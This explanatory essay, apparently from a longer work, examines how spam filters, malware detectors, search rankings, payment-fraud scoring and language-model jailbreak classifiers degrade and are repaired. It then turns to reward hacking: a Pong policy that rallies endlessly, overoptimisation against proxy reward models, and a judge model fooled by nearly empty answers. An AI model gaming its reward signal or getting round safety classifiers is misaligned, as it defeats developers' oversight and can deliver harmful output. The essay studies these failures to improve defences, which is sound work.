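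The site didn't take payments, but those purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or just under $8 per million messages. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million. Anyone who paid that price would have lost about nine tenths of what they spent, even before the pharmacy took its share. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were running the campaign themselves instead of paying someone else for delivery.

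"Spamalytics" estimated that the whole botnet could bring in about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam. The estimate is rough because it scales up 28 purchases from about 1.5% of the botnet, and by luck alone that number could easily have been 20 or 40. The paper also warned against applying its success rate to other kinds of spam.

Filters were only one reason for the low success rate. Some messages never reached a mail server, many people ignored the ones they received, and hardly any visitors to the site tried to buy. But every message a filter stops reduces the spammer's already very small income. An improvement that looks minor to the provider, from 99% to 99.9% of spam blocked, cuts the number of messages a spammer gets delivered by nine tenths.

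Spammers also depend on services outside email, including banks. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from advertisement to sale. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis.

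The 95% figure takes into account how much spam advertised each shop. Levchenko and colleagues didn't buy from every site, so they assumed that all the sites of one brand or sales program used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption, with only two exceptions.

Banks matter more than the other services because they are hard to replace:

| What a defender can block | What the spammer then needs | Cost of replacing it |
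|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Different words | Almost nothing |
| A sending computer | Another infected computer | About 0.5 to 20 cents to buy in 2011 |
| A domain | A new domain | Under $1 if bought in bulk |
| A bank account for card payments | Another bank willing to take the business | Setup fees and a wait of several days to weeks |

When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found that many sellers had changed banks. Only one of the banks the sellers moved to was new to the study, although three pharmacy sales programs had switched to it. Virus Bulletin nevertheless doubted that closing the three main banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

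### Bulk spam and targeted fraud

The economics are different if a criminal writes to a few carefully chosen people. In the business email compromise described earlier, one persuasive request for a transfer may be worth more than thousands of pill sales. The table compares two invented operations, each costing $1,000 to run.

| | Bulk advertisement | Targeted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 100 million | 200 |
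| Chance that a delivered message succeeds | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Income from one success | $50 | $50,000 |
| Average profit if the filter blocks 80% | $1,000 | $19,000 |
| Average profit if the filter blocks 95% | −$500 | $4,000 |
| Average profit if the filter blocks 99% | −$900 | $0 |

The bulk spammer breaks even when the filter blocks 90% of messages. Above that rate, sending more increases the loss. The fraudster still makes money on average until the filter blocks 99%.

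It is also harder for a filter to stop 99% of targeted fraud. Each bulk message resembles millions of others, so a filter can learn to recognize a whole campaign from a few labeled examples. Two hundred messages written for different people may have little in common, and a fraudster who sends them from hijacked business accounts also benefits from the owners' reputations. If the filter stops only half of them, the chance of at least one success falls from 87% to 63%, and the fraudster can bring it back to 87% by sending another 200.

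The time a person needed to research each victim used to limit such attacks. Language models may make that research cheaper. In the example, if each message cost $1 instead of $5, the fraudster would still make $800 on average with a filter that blocked 99% of messages.

### Has filtering won?

Filtering has largely kept bulk spam out of the inbox. Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, but only a small fraction of it reached users. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* quotes a Google manager who put the spam share of Gmail's incoming mail at 50–70%. If 60% of incoming mail is spam and the filter misses 0.1% of it, about one in 670 inbox messages is spam.

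But spammers haven't given up, and providers have to keep paying to hold them off. Kanich and colleagues thought that years of new defences had changed how spammers worked without significantly changing the size of the problem. Content filters, for example, forced spammers to make every message different and to send even more of them. Around 2006, organisations were spending more than $1 billion a year on anti-spam technology, as much as nearly 300 pharmacy operations the size of Storm's would have earned.

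Spammers who can't reach Gmail users may still make a living from people with weaker protection. Kanich and colleagues found many small mail services that appeared to have no effective defence against spam. Each received little of Storm's spam, but together they made up a sizeable audience. Recipients in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria responded to spam much more often than those in the United States, which the researchers attributed mostly to differences in filtering and in how well people knew to avoid spam.

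The contest with bulk spammers is therefore better described as a costly stalemate than as the victory most users see. If filtering had won outright, providers could stop collecting labels and updating blacklists. Experience in the 2000s suggests that they can't, because a filter's training mail went out of date within weeks. The stalemate favours providers because they can spread their costs over hundreds of millions of users, while a spammer has to recover his from a handful of sales.

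The case that filtering has contained targeted fraud is weaker. High blocking rates don't show whether it has, because they count a pill advertisement and a $50,000 fraud as one message each.

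## Do other learned defences show the same pattern?

Spam may be unusually easy to defend against. A bulk campaign earns little per message, it gives the next filter thousands of examples to learn from, and one missed copy rarely does much harm. Antivirus companies, search engines, banks and chatbot developers also score inputs that someone wants to disguise, but a single success against them can be worth far more. If their defences weaken and recover as spam filters do, the pattern is probably not specific to email.

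### Why malware detectors look better than they are

A learned malware detector examines a program and scores how likely it is to be malicious. To test one, researchers often shuffle all the programs they have collected, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. This random split makes the detector look more accurate than it would be in real use, because malware comes in families of closely related programs. After shuffling, nearly every family has members in the training data, even families that first appeared at the end of the collection period. In real use, the detector also has to detect families that nobody had seen when its training ended.

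Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware. They compared two well-known detectors. DREBIN adds up weights for an app's features, such as the permissions it requests, much as a linear spam filter does with words. MaMaDroid looks for patterns in which functions call which others. The score was F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the malware (high recall) and most of what it flags really is malware (high precision):

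F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With apps split at random between training and testing, the detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

The share of malware in the test also affects a detector's F1 score. MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in a test where 86% of the apps were malware. The share among real Android apps is closer to 10%. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it flags 80 malicious apps and 18 legitimate ones, for an F1 of 0.81. If 900 of the 1,000 are malware, the same detector flags 720 malicious apps and only 2 legitimate ones, and its F1 rises to 0.89.

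A poor test can also rank detectors in the wrong order. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three detectors in the study, but when they were tested in time order, a neural network did best, with an average F1 of 0.64 over the two years. DREBIN did better than the network for the first few months and then fell behind. Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that linear detectors like DREBIN tend to rely on a few features that work very well on the training data but may later become obsolete. Large weights on a few features also made Lowd and Meek's maxent spam filter easy to beat.

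### A detector from 2014 meets the apps of 2025

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed the decay for much longer in *LAMDA*, using about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and then left them unchanged. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Apps in the test | F1 | Malware missed | Legitimate apps flagged |
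|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

False positives became slightly rarer as the detector aged, but the share of malware it missed rose to nearly two thirds. Such decay is easy to overlook, because users notice false alarms but usually not the malware a detector misses.

The fall in F1 probably exaggerates the decay a little. The first test included apps from December 2013, but the detector had already trained on most of 2014, so some of its training data again came from after the apps it was tested on. The collection also contains less malware in some later years, which lowers F1 even if the detector works equally well. The miss rate doesn't depend on how much malware the collection contains, so it is better evidence, but it varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage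 points across the years and repeated runs in the 2016–2017 test.

How fast a detector decays also depends on the dataset. When Haque and colleagues repeated the experiment on an older set of Android apps, LightGBM trained on apps from 2012 had a miss rate of 22% in 2013 and 45% in 2015–2018. Its miss rate started higher than in the original experiment but rose less.

### What do fresh labels buy?

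Pendlebury and colleagues also measured what retraining restores and how many labels it takes. Each month they labelled new apps and added them to the training data. When they could label only some, they used active learning, which here means choosing the apps the detector classified with the least confidence. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. The working-days column below divides their label counts by that rate.

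| New apps labelled | Labels over two years | Working days | Average F1: DREBIN | Average F1: MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For DREBIN, nine days of labelling gave more than half of the improvement available from labelling every app, and labelling more than a quarter of the apps brought no further improvement. Retraining therefore takes much less work than it first appears, if the defender labels the right examples.

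Even when every new app was labelled, neither detector regained its random-split score. Those scores depended on knowledge of the future, so they may never have been achievable. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, still found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

Measures that need no new labels create other problems. Pendlebury and colleagues had DREBIN set aside apps it classified with low confidence, which raised its average F1 to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps for people to check. The same measure made MaMaDroid slightly worse. Training MaMaDroid on a larger share of malware raised its F1 from 0.32 to 0.53, but the number of legitimate apps it flagged rose from 274 to 4,160. Many users would consider that increase in false alarms too large to justify the change, but F1 alone does not show it.

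Nobody can label all the malware that now appears. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 300,000 new samples of Android malware turn up every month. A team of analysts labelling 80 a day would get through less than 1% of them. Antivirus companies can also take weeks to agree on what a new variant is.

The CITADEL paper reports that an earlier active-learning method reached an F1 of 0.92 on a seven-year collection of apps but only 0.43 on the twelve-year LAMDA collection, despite continuing to learn from new labels. CITADEL reached 0.78 on LAMDA by also learning from unlabelled apps. When its prediction for an unlabelled app has at least 95% confidence, it treats that prediction as the label and learns to make the same prediction for a randomly altered copy. The two collections differ in more than length, so the drop from 0.92 to 0.43 doesn't show how much the extra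 years lowered the score. On another twelve-year collection, CITADEL scored only 0.45.

Defenders can save work by retraining only when the data has changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared four kinds of classifier on 20 combinations of malware families. They never retrained some classifiers, retrained others at regular intervals, and retrained the rest only when an alarm detected a change. One alarm learns what normal samples look like and tracks the ratio of unusual samples to normal ones, so it needs no labels. Retraining on an alarm was only slightly less accurate than regular retraining and needed substantially fewer refits. But an adversary who learns how the alarm works may be able to avoid setting it off, as Sethi and Kantardzic warned.

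A more ambitious idea is to make the first detector last longer by training it to rely on signs of malware that stay useful over time, as *TIF* (2025) describes. In tests on apps from the year after training, this detector performed nearly as well as detectors that had received fresh labels every month. That is encouraging, but one year is short compared with the period over which detectors decayed in LAMDA.

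### Ordinary drift and deliberate evasion

Some of the decay would have happened without any adversary, because both legitimate and malicious programs change as Android gains new functions and developers change how they write apps. Malware authors also alter their code to escape detection, but those whose code is in these collections were trying to evade the products people used at the time. They could not respond to the detectors in the experiments, a limitation that the TREC spam tests shared.

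Coping with drift and resisting evasion are largely separate problems for a malware detector. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested both over three years and found that no earlier strategy improved both. When a detector was trained on disguised malware, an approach similar to Li and colleagues' simulated spammer, attacks succeeded only about 0.1% of the time. Updating that detector with active learning on ordinary new apps helped it cope with drift, but attacks then succeeded about 20% of the time.

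They avoided most of this loss by including disguised malware in every round of retraining. Attack success stayed at 0.6%, and the average F1 was 0.49, almost the same as the 0.50 from active learning alone. So retraining on recent data can partly undo a defence against deliberate evasion, and a defender who checks only accuracy on new data wouldn't notice. The attacks stayed fixed throughout the three years, so an attacker who also keeps learning might succeed more often than 0.6% of the time.

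### Search rankings between updates

Website owners compete for position in web search results through search engine optimisation (SEO), which means changing a page so that it ranks higher. Some SEO helps readers, but some lifts poor pages above better ones. Search companies reveal little about how they fight the second kind, so outsiders can't tell how much of a ranking update is retraining and how much is new hand-written rules.

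Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, studied product reviews. The motive for SEO is strong there because many review pages contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks or buys. The researchers collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches, from "best headphones" to "best anvils", on Google (through the privacy service Startpage), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, a period in which Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking.

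Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Google and just over 40% of those from Bing and DuckDuckGo, compared with about 2% of pages in a large collection from the whole web. Higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links on average.

ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses a simple text-matching formula, returned affiliate pages only 18% of the time. This doesn't mean its formula is better, because ChatNoir searched a smaller collection of pages and website owners have no reason to optimise for it. An old method can look more robust than a sophisticated one because nobody is trying to game it.

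Bevendorff and colleagues measured the effect of updates by tracking the number of affiliate links that only 5% of results exceeded. For Google, this number dropped sharply after September 2022, then fell again after updates in February and April 2023. Affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. Sites that published only mass-produced reviews often vanished from the results within two weeks of an update, and some later returned.

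The researchers concluded that Google's updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect, though its results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. On Bing, the number of links on the heaviest pages started much higher and fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had done anything to cause the drop. They also found that the text of the results became more repetitive on all the search engines, which they took as a sign of falling quality.

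This evidence is weaker than the malware experiments. Bevendorff and colleagues had no comparison group of searches unaffected by the updates, and a careful review can contain affiliate links too. Their data end less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to how search engines handle large amounts of AI-written text.

Magazines were the most common kind of site to newly appear in the results, and the researchers thought that adding a low-quality review section to a respectable site had become lucrative. A ranking function has trouble with such pages because the rest of the site is good, so Google relies partly on a written policy. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* defends this anti-spam policy against an investigation by the European Commission, and notes that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim. Publishers that lose their ranking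 can complain to a regulator, an option spammers rarely have when a filter blocks their mail.

### Is payment fraud under control?

Banks can use a learned function to score each payment for risk, but fraud is so rare that false positives outnumber real cases. The Paypers, a news site about payments, reports that 0.015% of payments with cards from the European Economic Area were fraudulent in the first half of 2023, or 150 in a million. Suppose a detector catches all 150 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate payments. It then flags about 1,000 legitimate payments, so only 13% of its alarms are real. A bank that refused every flagged payment would annoy far more customers than it protected.

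European law therefore relies heavily on strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found in a joint report (EBA, 2025) that this remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop. They put fraud in 2024 at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or €1 in every €50,000, and described the rate as stable.

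The amount of money lost did grow, from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024, according to The Paypers. The growth may come from a larger volume of payments, but the published rate is rounded too heavily to confirm this. Anything from 0.0015% to 0.0025% rounds to 0.002%, so the rate could have risen by a fifth without changing the published figure.

A single fraud rate also hides large differences between kinds of payment. In the first half of 2023, fraud made up 0.031% of the value of card payments but only 0.001% of the value of credit transfers, which are direct payments from one bank account to another. The overall rate is close to the rate for transfers because they move far more money, so card fraud could rise noticeably with little effect on the overall rate.

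Payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than payments without it, especially for cards. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher for some cross-border payments. The law firm A&O Shearman thinks fraudsters may be exploiting exemptions from the authentication rules. If so, they are avoiding the defence, as spammers did when they moved their text into images.

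The ECB (2025) highlights the manipulation of payers as a growing kind of fraud. A criminal who persuades someone to make a transfer doesn't have to steal a password, because the genuine customer completes every check. According to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers that year, mainly because of such scams. Similarly, mail from a hijacked business account passes every test of who sent it.

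The official figures combine the effects of authentication, fraud scoring and customers' caution, so a stable total is weak evidence that any learned fraud detector has remained effective. The regulators credit authentication.

### Classifiers that guard language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the refusal, and a universal jailbreak is a strategy that works for many different requests. Universal jailbreaks are especially worrying because an attacker can reuse them, much as a spammer reuses a list of good words.

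Anthropic gave its Claude models a second line of defence called Constitutional Classifiers. These separate models score the conversation and can stop an answer while Claude is still writing it. Anthropic trained them from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is and isn't allowed. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

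A success rate of 4.4% is low for one attempt, but a persistent attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and getting one answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, so a better test is to let people keep trying.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The prototype was tuned for robustness and refused many more requests than later versions. Anthropic later reported that its bounty program had produced one universal jailbreak. It also reported that the first classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

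Adaptive attackers have often defeated defences that did well on fixed tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the second version of Constitutional Classifiers, starts from the expectation that this will happen again. The researchers attacked the first version again, identified two kinds of attack it was vulnerable to, and redesigned the system. They could then test the new design against known weaknesses before outsiders could exploit them on a large scale.

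*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new system refused only 0.05% of real traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline classifier. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a way to get answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

Reducing refusals while increasing robustness is a better result than moving a threshold could achieve. But an attack counted as a success only if it worked on all eight questions, and one that worked on seven might still do serious harm. The evidence also comes from the company that built the system, and it covers two versions of one product. It can't show how long the second version will last.

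Anthropic supplements the classifiers with a continuing bounty program that pays people to report universal jailbreaks, including ones already circulating in public. It also uses the program to test whether its monitoring detects attacks, and has offered bounties for breaking an updated classifier before deploying it publicly. Spam filters never had much of an equivalent, because spammers had no reason to tell Hotmail which words worked. A bounty gives attackers a reason to report a jailbreak, at least if it pays more than they could gain by keeping the jailbreak to themselves.

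### The four cases side by side

Malware detection is the most similar to spam filtering. Detectors get worse without updates and recover much of the lost performance when people label new examples. The main difference is that labelling malware takes more work. A Hotmail user could recognise spam in seconds, while an average company can label only about 80 programs a day by hand. Search has the clearest record of defences repeatedly being repaired and then failing again. For payments and language models, published evidence of success is mostly about whole systems or single versions, so it doesn't show that a learned function can withstand adversaries by itself.

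| Defence | How fast performance falls | What retraining or updating restores | What else the defender relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detectors | Misses rose from 2% to about 50% within three years in LAMDA | DREBIN's F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.71 with 1% of new apps labelled, and to 0.82 with all of them | Human analysts, and quarantine for uncertain cases |
| Search rankings | Affiliate pages regained ground between updates, within months | Updates removed many spam sites, often only for a while | Written spam policies |
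| Payment fraud | Unclear for learned detectors; total losses rose by a fifth in 2024 | Unclear, because official figures don't separate it from other measures | Strong customer authentication |
| Safeguard classifiers | Unclear; a bounty program produced one universal jailbreak against the first version | A redesign withstood 1,700 hours of attacks with fewer refusals | Bounties, monitoring, and the model's own refusals |

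## What happens when an AI is trained against a fixed reward model?

Spammers deliberately try to fool filters, but reinforcement learning can fool a reward model without anyone intending it, because training makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not those scores are accurate.

Suppose a chatbot writes two equally good answers to a prompt, but the reward model overrates one, say because it opens with a confident phrase. Training makes that phrase more common, so the next batch contains more answers with it, and those get reinforced too.

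If the reward model underrates an answer, such as an honest "I'm not sure", the policy usually soon stops giving it, and the error no longer affects any score. Training therefore moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. The largest errors are likely to be on kinds of answers that the reward model saw few examples of in its own training, so the policy often ends up giving those.

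### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in 2017. Their method normally collected comparisons throughout training, so the reward predictor kept learning about the policy's current behavior. To test how much this mattered, they also trained policies with a predictor that learned only from comparisons made at the beginning.

The results were poor, and sometimes strange. In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. With the fixed predictor, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The predictor had captured only part of the real reward. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the early clips probably gave the predictor little information about winning them.

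*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up on nine Atari games, also reported reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. These early studies showed that reward hacking occurs, but they didn't show how much a policy could be trained against a reward model before quality began to fall.

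### Measuring the decline

Measuring this with people is expensive, because someone has to judge answers from every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters. Its score, called the gold reward, stood in for true quality. They had this model label 100,000 comparisons, then used those to train and test smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

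They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm that appears in the first section's penalty:

KL = sum over all answers of P(now) × ln [ P(now) / P(start) ]

For example, suppose a policy at first gives each of two answers half the time, and after training gives one of them 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training hadn't changed the policy, the divergence would be zero.

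Gao and colleagues tested two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. Best-of-n does not change the policy. It samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

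best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The gold reward starts at zero. α describes how fast it rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down again. Both are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty in the first section.)

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at the peak, d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gold reward is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain would be gone, but getting that far would require choosing the best of about 200 billion answers.

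Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it reaches 1.8 at d = 4.5, and the gain falls to zero by d = 12.2.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. The other formula is less secure, and they noted that it is probably wrong for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

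*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. A curve with d² in place of d ln d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

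### A sponge, a tornado and a pothole

Gao and colleagues give an example of best-of-n selection with a small proxy reward model of 12 million parameters, using the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Number of answers to choose from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
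| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy gave the right answer the highest score out of 10, but out of 100 it scored a tornado highest. Results for single questions are much more erratic than the averages, and the gold score recovers at the end here because the gold model rated the pothole slightly above the sponge. The gold model is itself a reward model with errors, and any errors it shares with the proxy would not show up as overoptimisation. The experiments also leave out the mistakes human labellers make, which a real reward model would learn too.

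### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors alone don't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution. When we select for high scores, the gain is divided between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the variance of the errors is a third of the variance in quality, three quarters of any rise in the score is real, so the score overstates the improvement but quality still rises.

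Answer quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Training against it then lengthens the answers past the point where more words help, into a range where the reward model's training data has nothing to correct the error. They expected that such errors caused most of the decline.

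"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" did not consider its models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and warned that its scaling curves might no longer hold for models that were.

### Do bigger reward models and more data help?

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, as the proxy grew, β fell smoothly while α stayed roughly constant. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the peak from 1.8 to 2.2 and moves it from d = 4.5 to 6.4. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality starts to fall.

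Training the proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times didn't.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. This is surprising because we might expect a larger, more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

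Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best attainable gain depends on the amount of data. Their model treats the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and give no information about the rest. The best of 2M draws is typically no more than √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations above average, so the gain can't grow faster than that. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the limit by 37%, from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

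They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold reward each proxy could reach did grow roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to ln M fitted about as well, so the experiment is better evidence that returns diminish quickly than that they follow one exact formula. The tests used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of answers, so they don't show how full reinforcement learning would behave.

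### Low average error is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons like those it learned from. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas, summarises a paper for ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, that explains why doing well on this check doesn't guarantee a good policy.

The paper measures a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. Suppose developers accept any reward model whose average error on the training distribution is at most ε, measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards. They want the policy that scores highest on this reward model to have regret below some limit. They have no guarantee of this if there is a policy that

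1. has regret at or above the limit, and
2. gives only answers that together make up less than ε of the training distribution.

The proof uses a reward model that is correct except on those rare answers, which it overrates by slightly more than the whole range of true rewards. Those answers then get the highest scores, so the bad policy is the best one under the reward model. But they are so rare in the training distribution that the average error is still below ε.

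For example, suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with something dangerous. The numbers here are invented.

| Answer | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful help in ordinary English | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| The same help in a very unusual style | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The average error is only about one thousandth (0.1% of 1.1), but a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the harmful answer in the unusual style every time, and its true reward is zero.

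If the training distribution includes every possible answer, a low enough error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. But the error has to be smaller for rarer answers, and a chatbot can write so many different answers that developers can't achieve the required accuracy. Choosing the training examples more carefully may not help either. If there are 1,000 styles of harmful answer, at least one must make up 0.1% of the data or less, however the developers divide it.

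These results concern the worst case. The theorem proves that a dangerous reward model can pass the check, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and describes the results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. The experiments by Gao and colleagues complement the theorem because their reward models came from ordinary training and still failed under enough optimisation.

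### What does a KL penalty do?

If the reward model is least reliable far from its training data, one precaution is to keep the policy near its starting point. The brake described in the first section does this. Researchers call it a KL penalty because, on average, it lowers the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence.

If the trained policy balances reward and penalty perfectly, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is how much higher the first answer scores and β is now the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of answer by 1 point, and the starting policy gives it once in 1,000 times. The trained policy gives it 13% of the time with β = 0.2, and 96% of the time with β = 0.1.

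The KL penalty would slow down a real improvement of 1 point exactly as much as a false one, because it depends only on how much the probabilities have changed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. The gold reward at a given KL divergence was no better with the penalty than without it, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

Early stopping is useful if developers know when quality peaks. Researchers can use the gold model to find that point in an experiment. Real training has no gold model, and the proxy's score keeps rising after quality peaks, so developers need some other measure of quality. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify an increase of about 2.3.

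KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger, because a large change in a policy's style can be harmless and a small change elsewhere can be serious. The theorem in Lukas's summary has a version for training with a KL penalty, and it is still negative if the starting policy gives some bad answers rarely enough, because the penalty grows slowly as answers get rarer. Always giving an answer that is ten times as rare adds only 2.3β to the penalty, while an error on that answer counts for a tenth as much in the reward model's training.

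### Asking several reward models

Another precaution is to train an ensemble, meaning several reward models that differ in their training samples or starting weights. Their scores should be similar where data is plentiful, but where it is scarce, little constrains the scores and they will often differ. Christiano and colleagues averaged three predictors and asked people to compare the clips on which the predictions differed most. They called this a crude way to find uncertain cases, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

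Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't give much protection against one very large error. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and a strange one 0, 1 and 5. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.5. If training uses the lowest of the three scores instead, the ordinary answer ranks higher, 1.4 against 0. However, the policy may then also avoid good answers that are unusual.

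But an ensemble can only reveal errors that its members don't share. If the training data made all three models favour long answers, they will agree in rating a long, empty answer too highly. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues. According to the second study's title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

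### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a large language model to score a policy's answers, either as a whole or against a rubric (a list of criteria such as "recommends seeing a doctor"). Such judges encode far more knowledge than the small proxies of 2022, but training can still exploit them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed into nearly empty answers, which a 72-billion-parameter judge accepted as correct. The paper also reports that majority voting was not a reliable defence.

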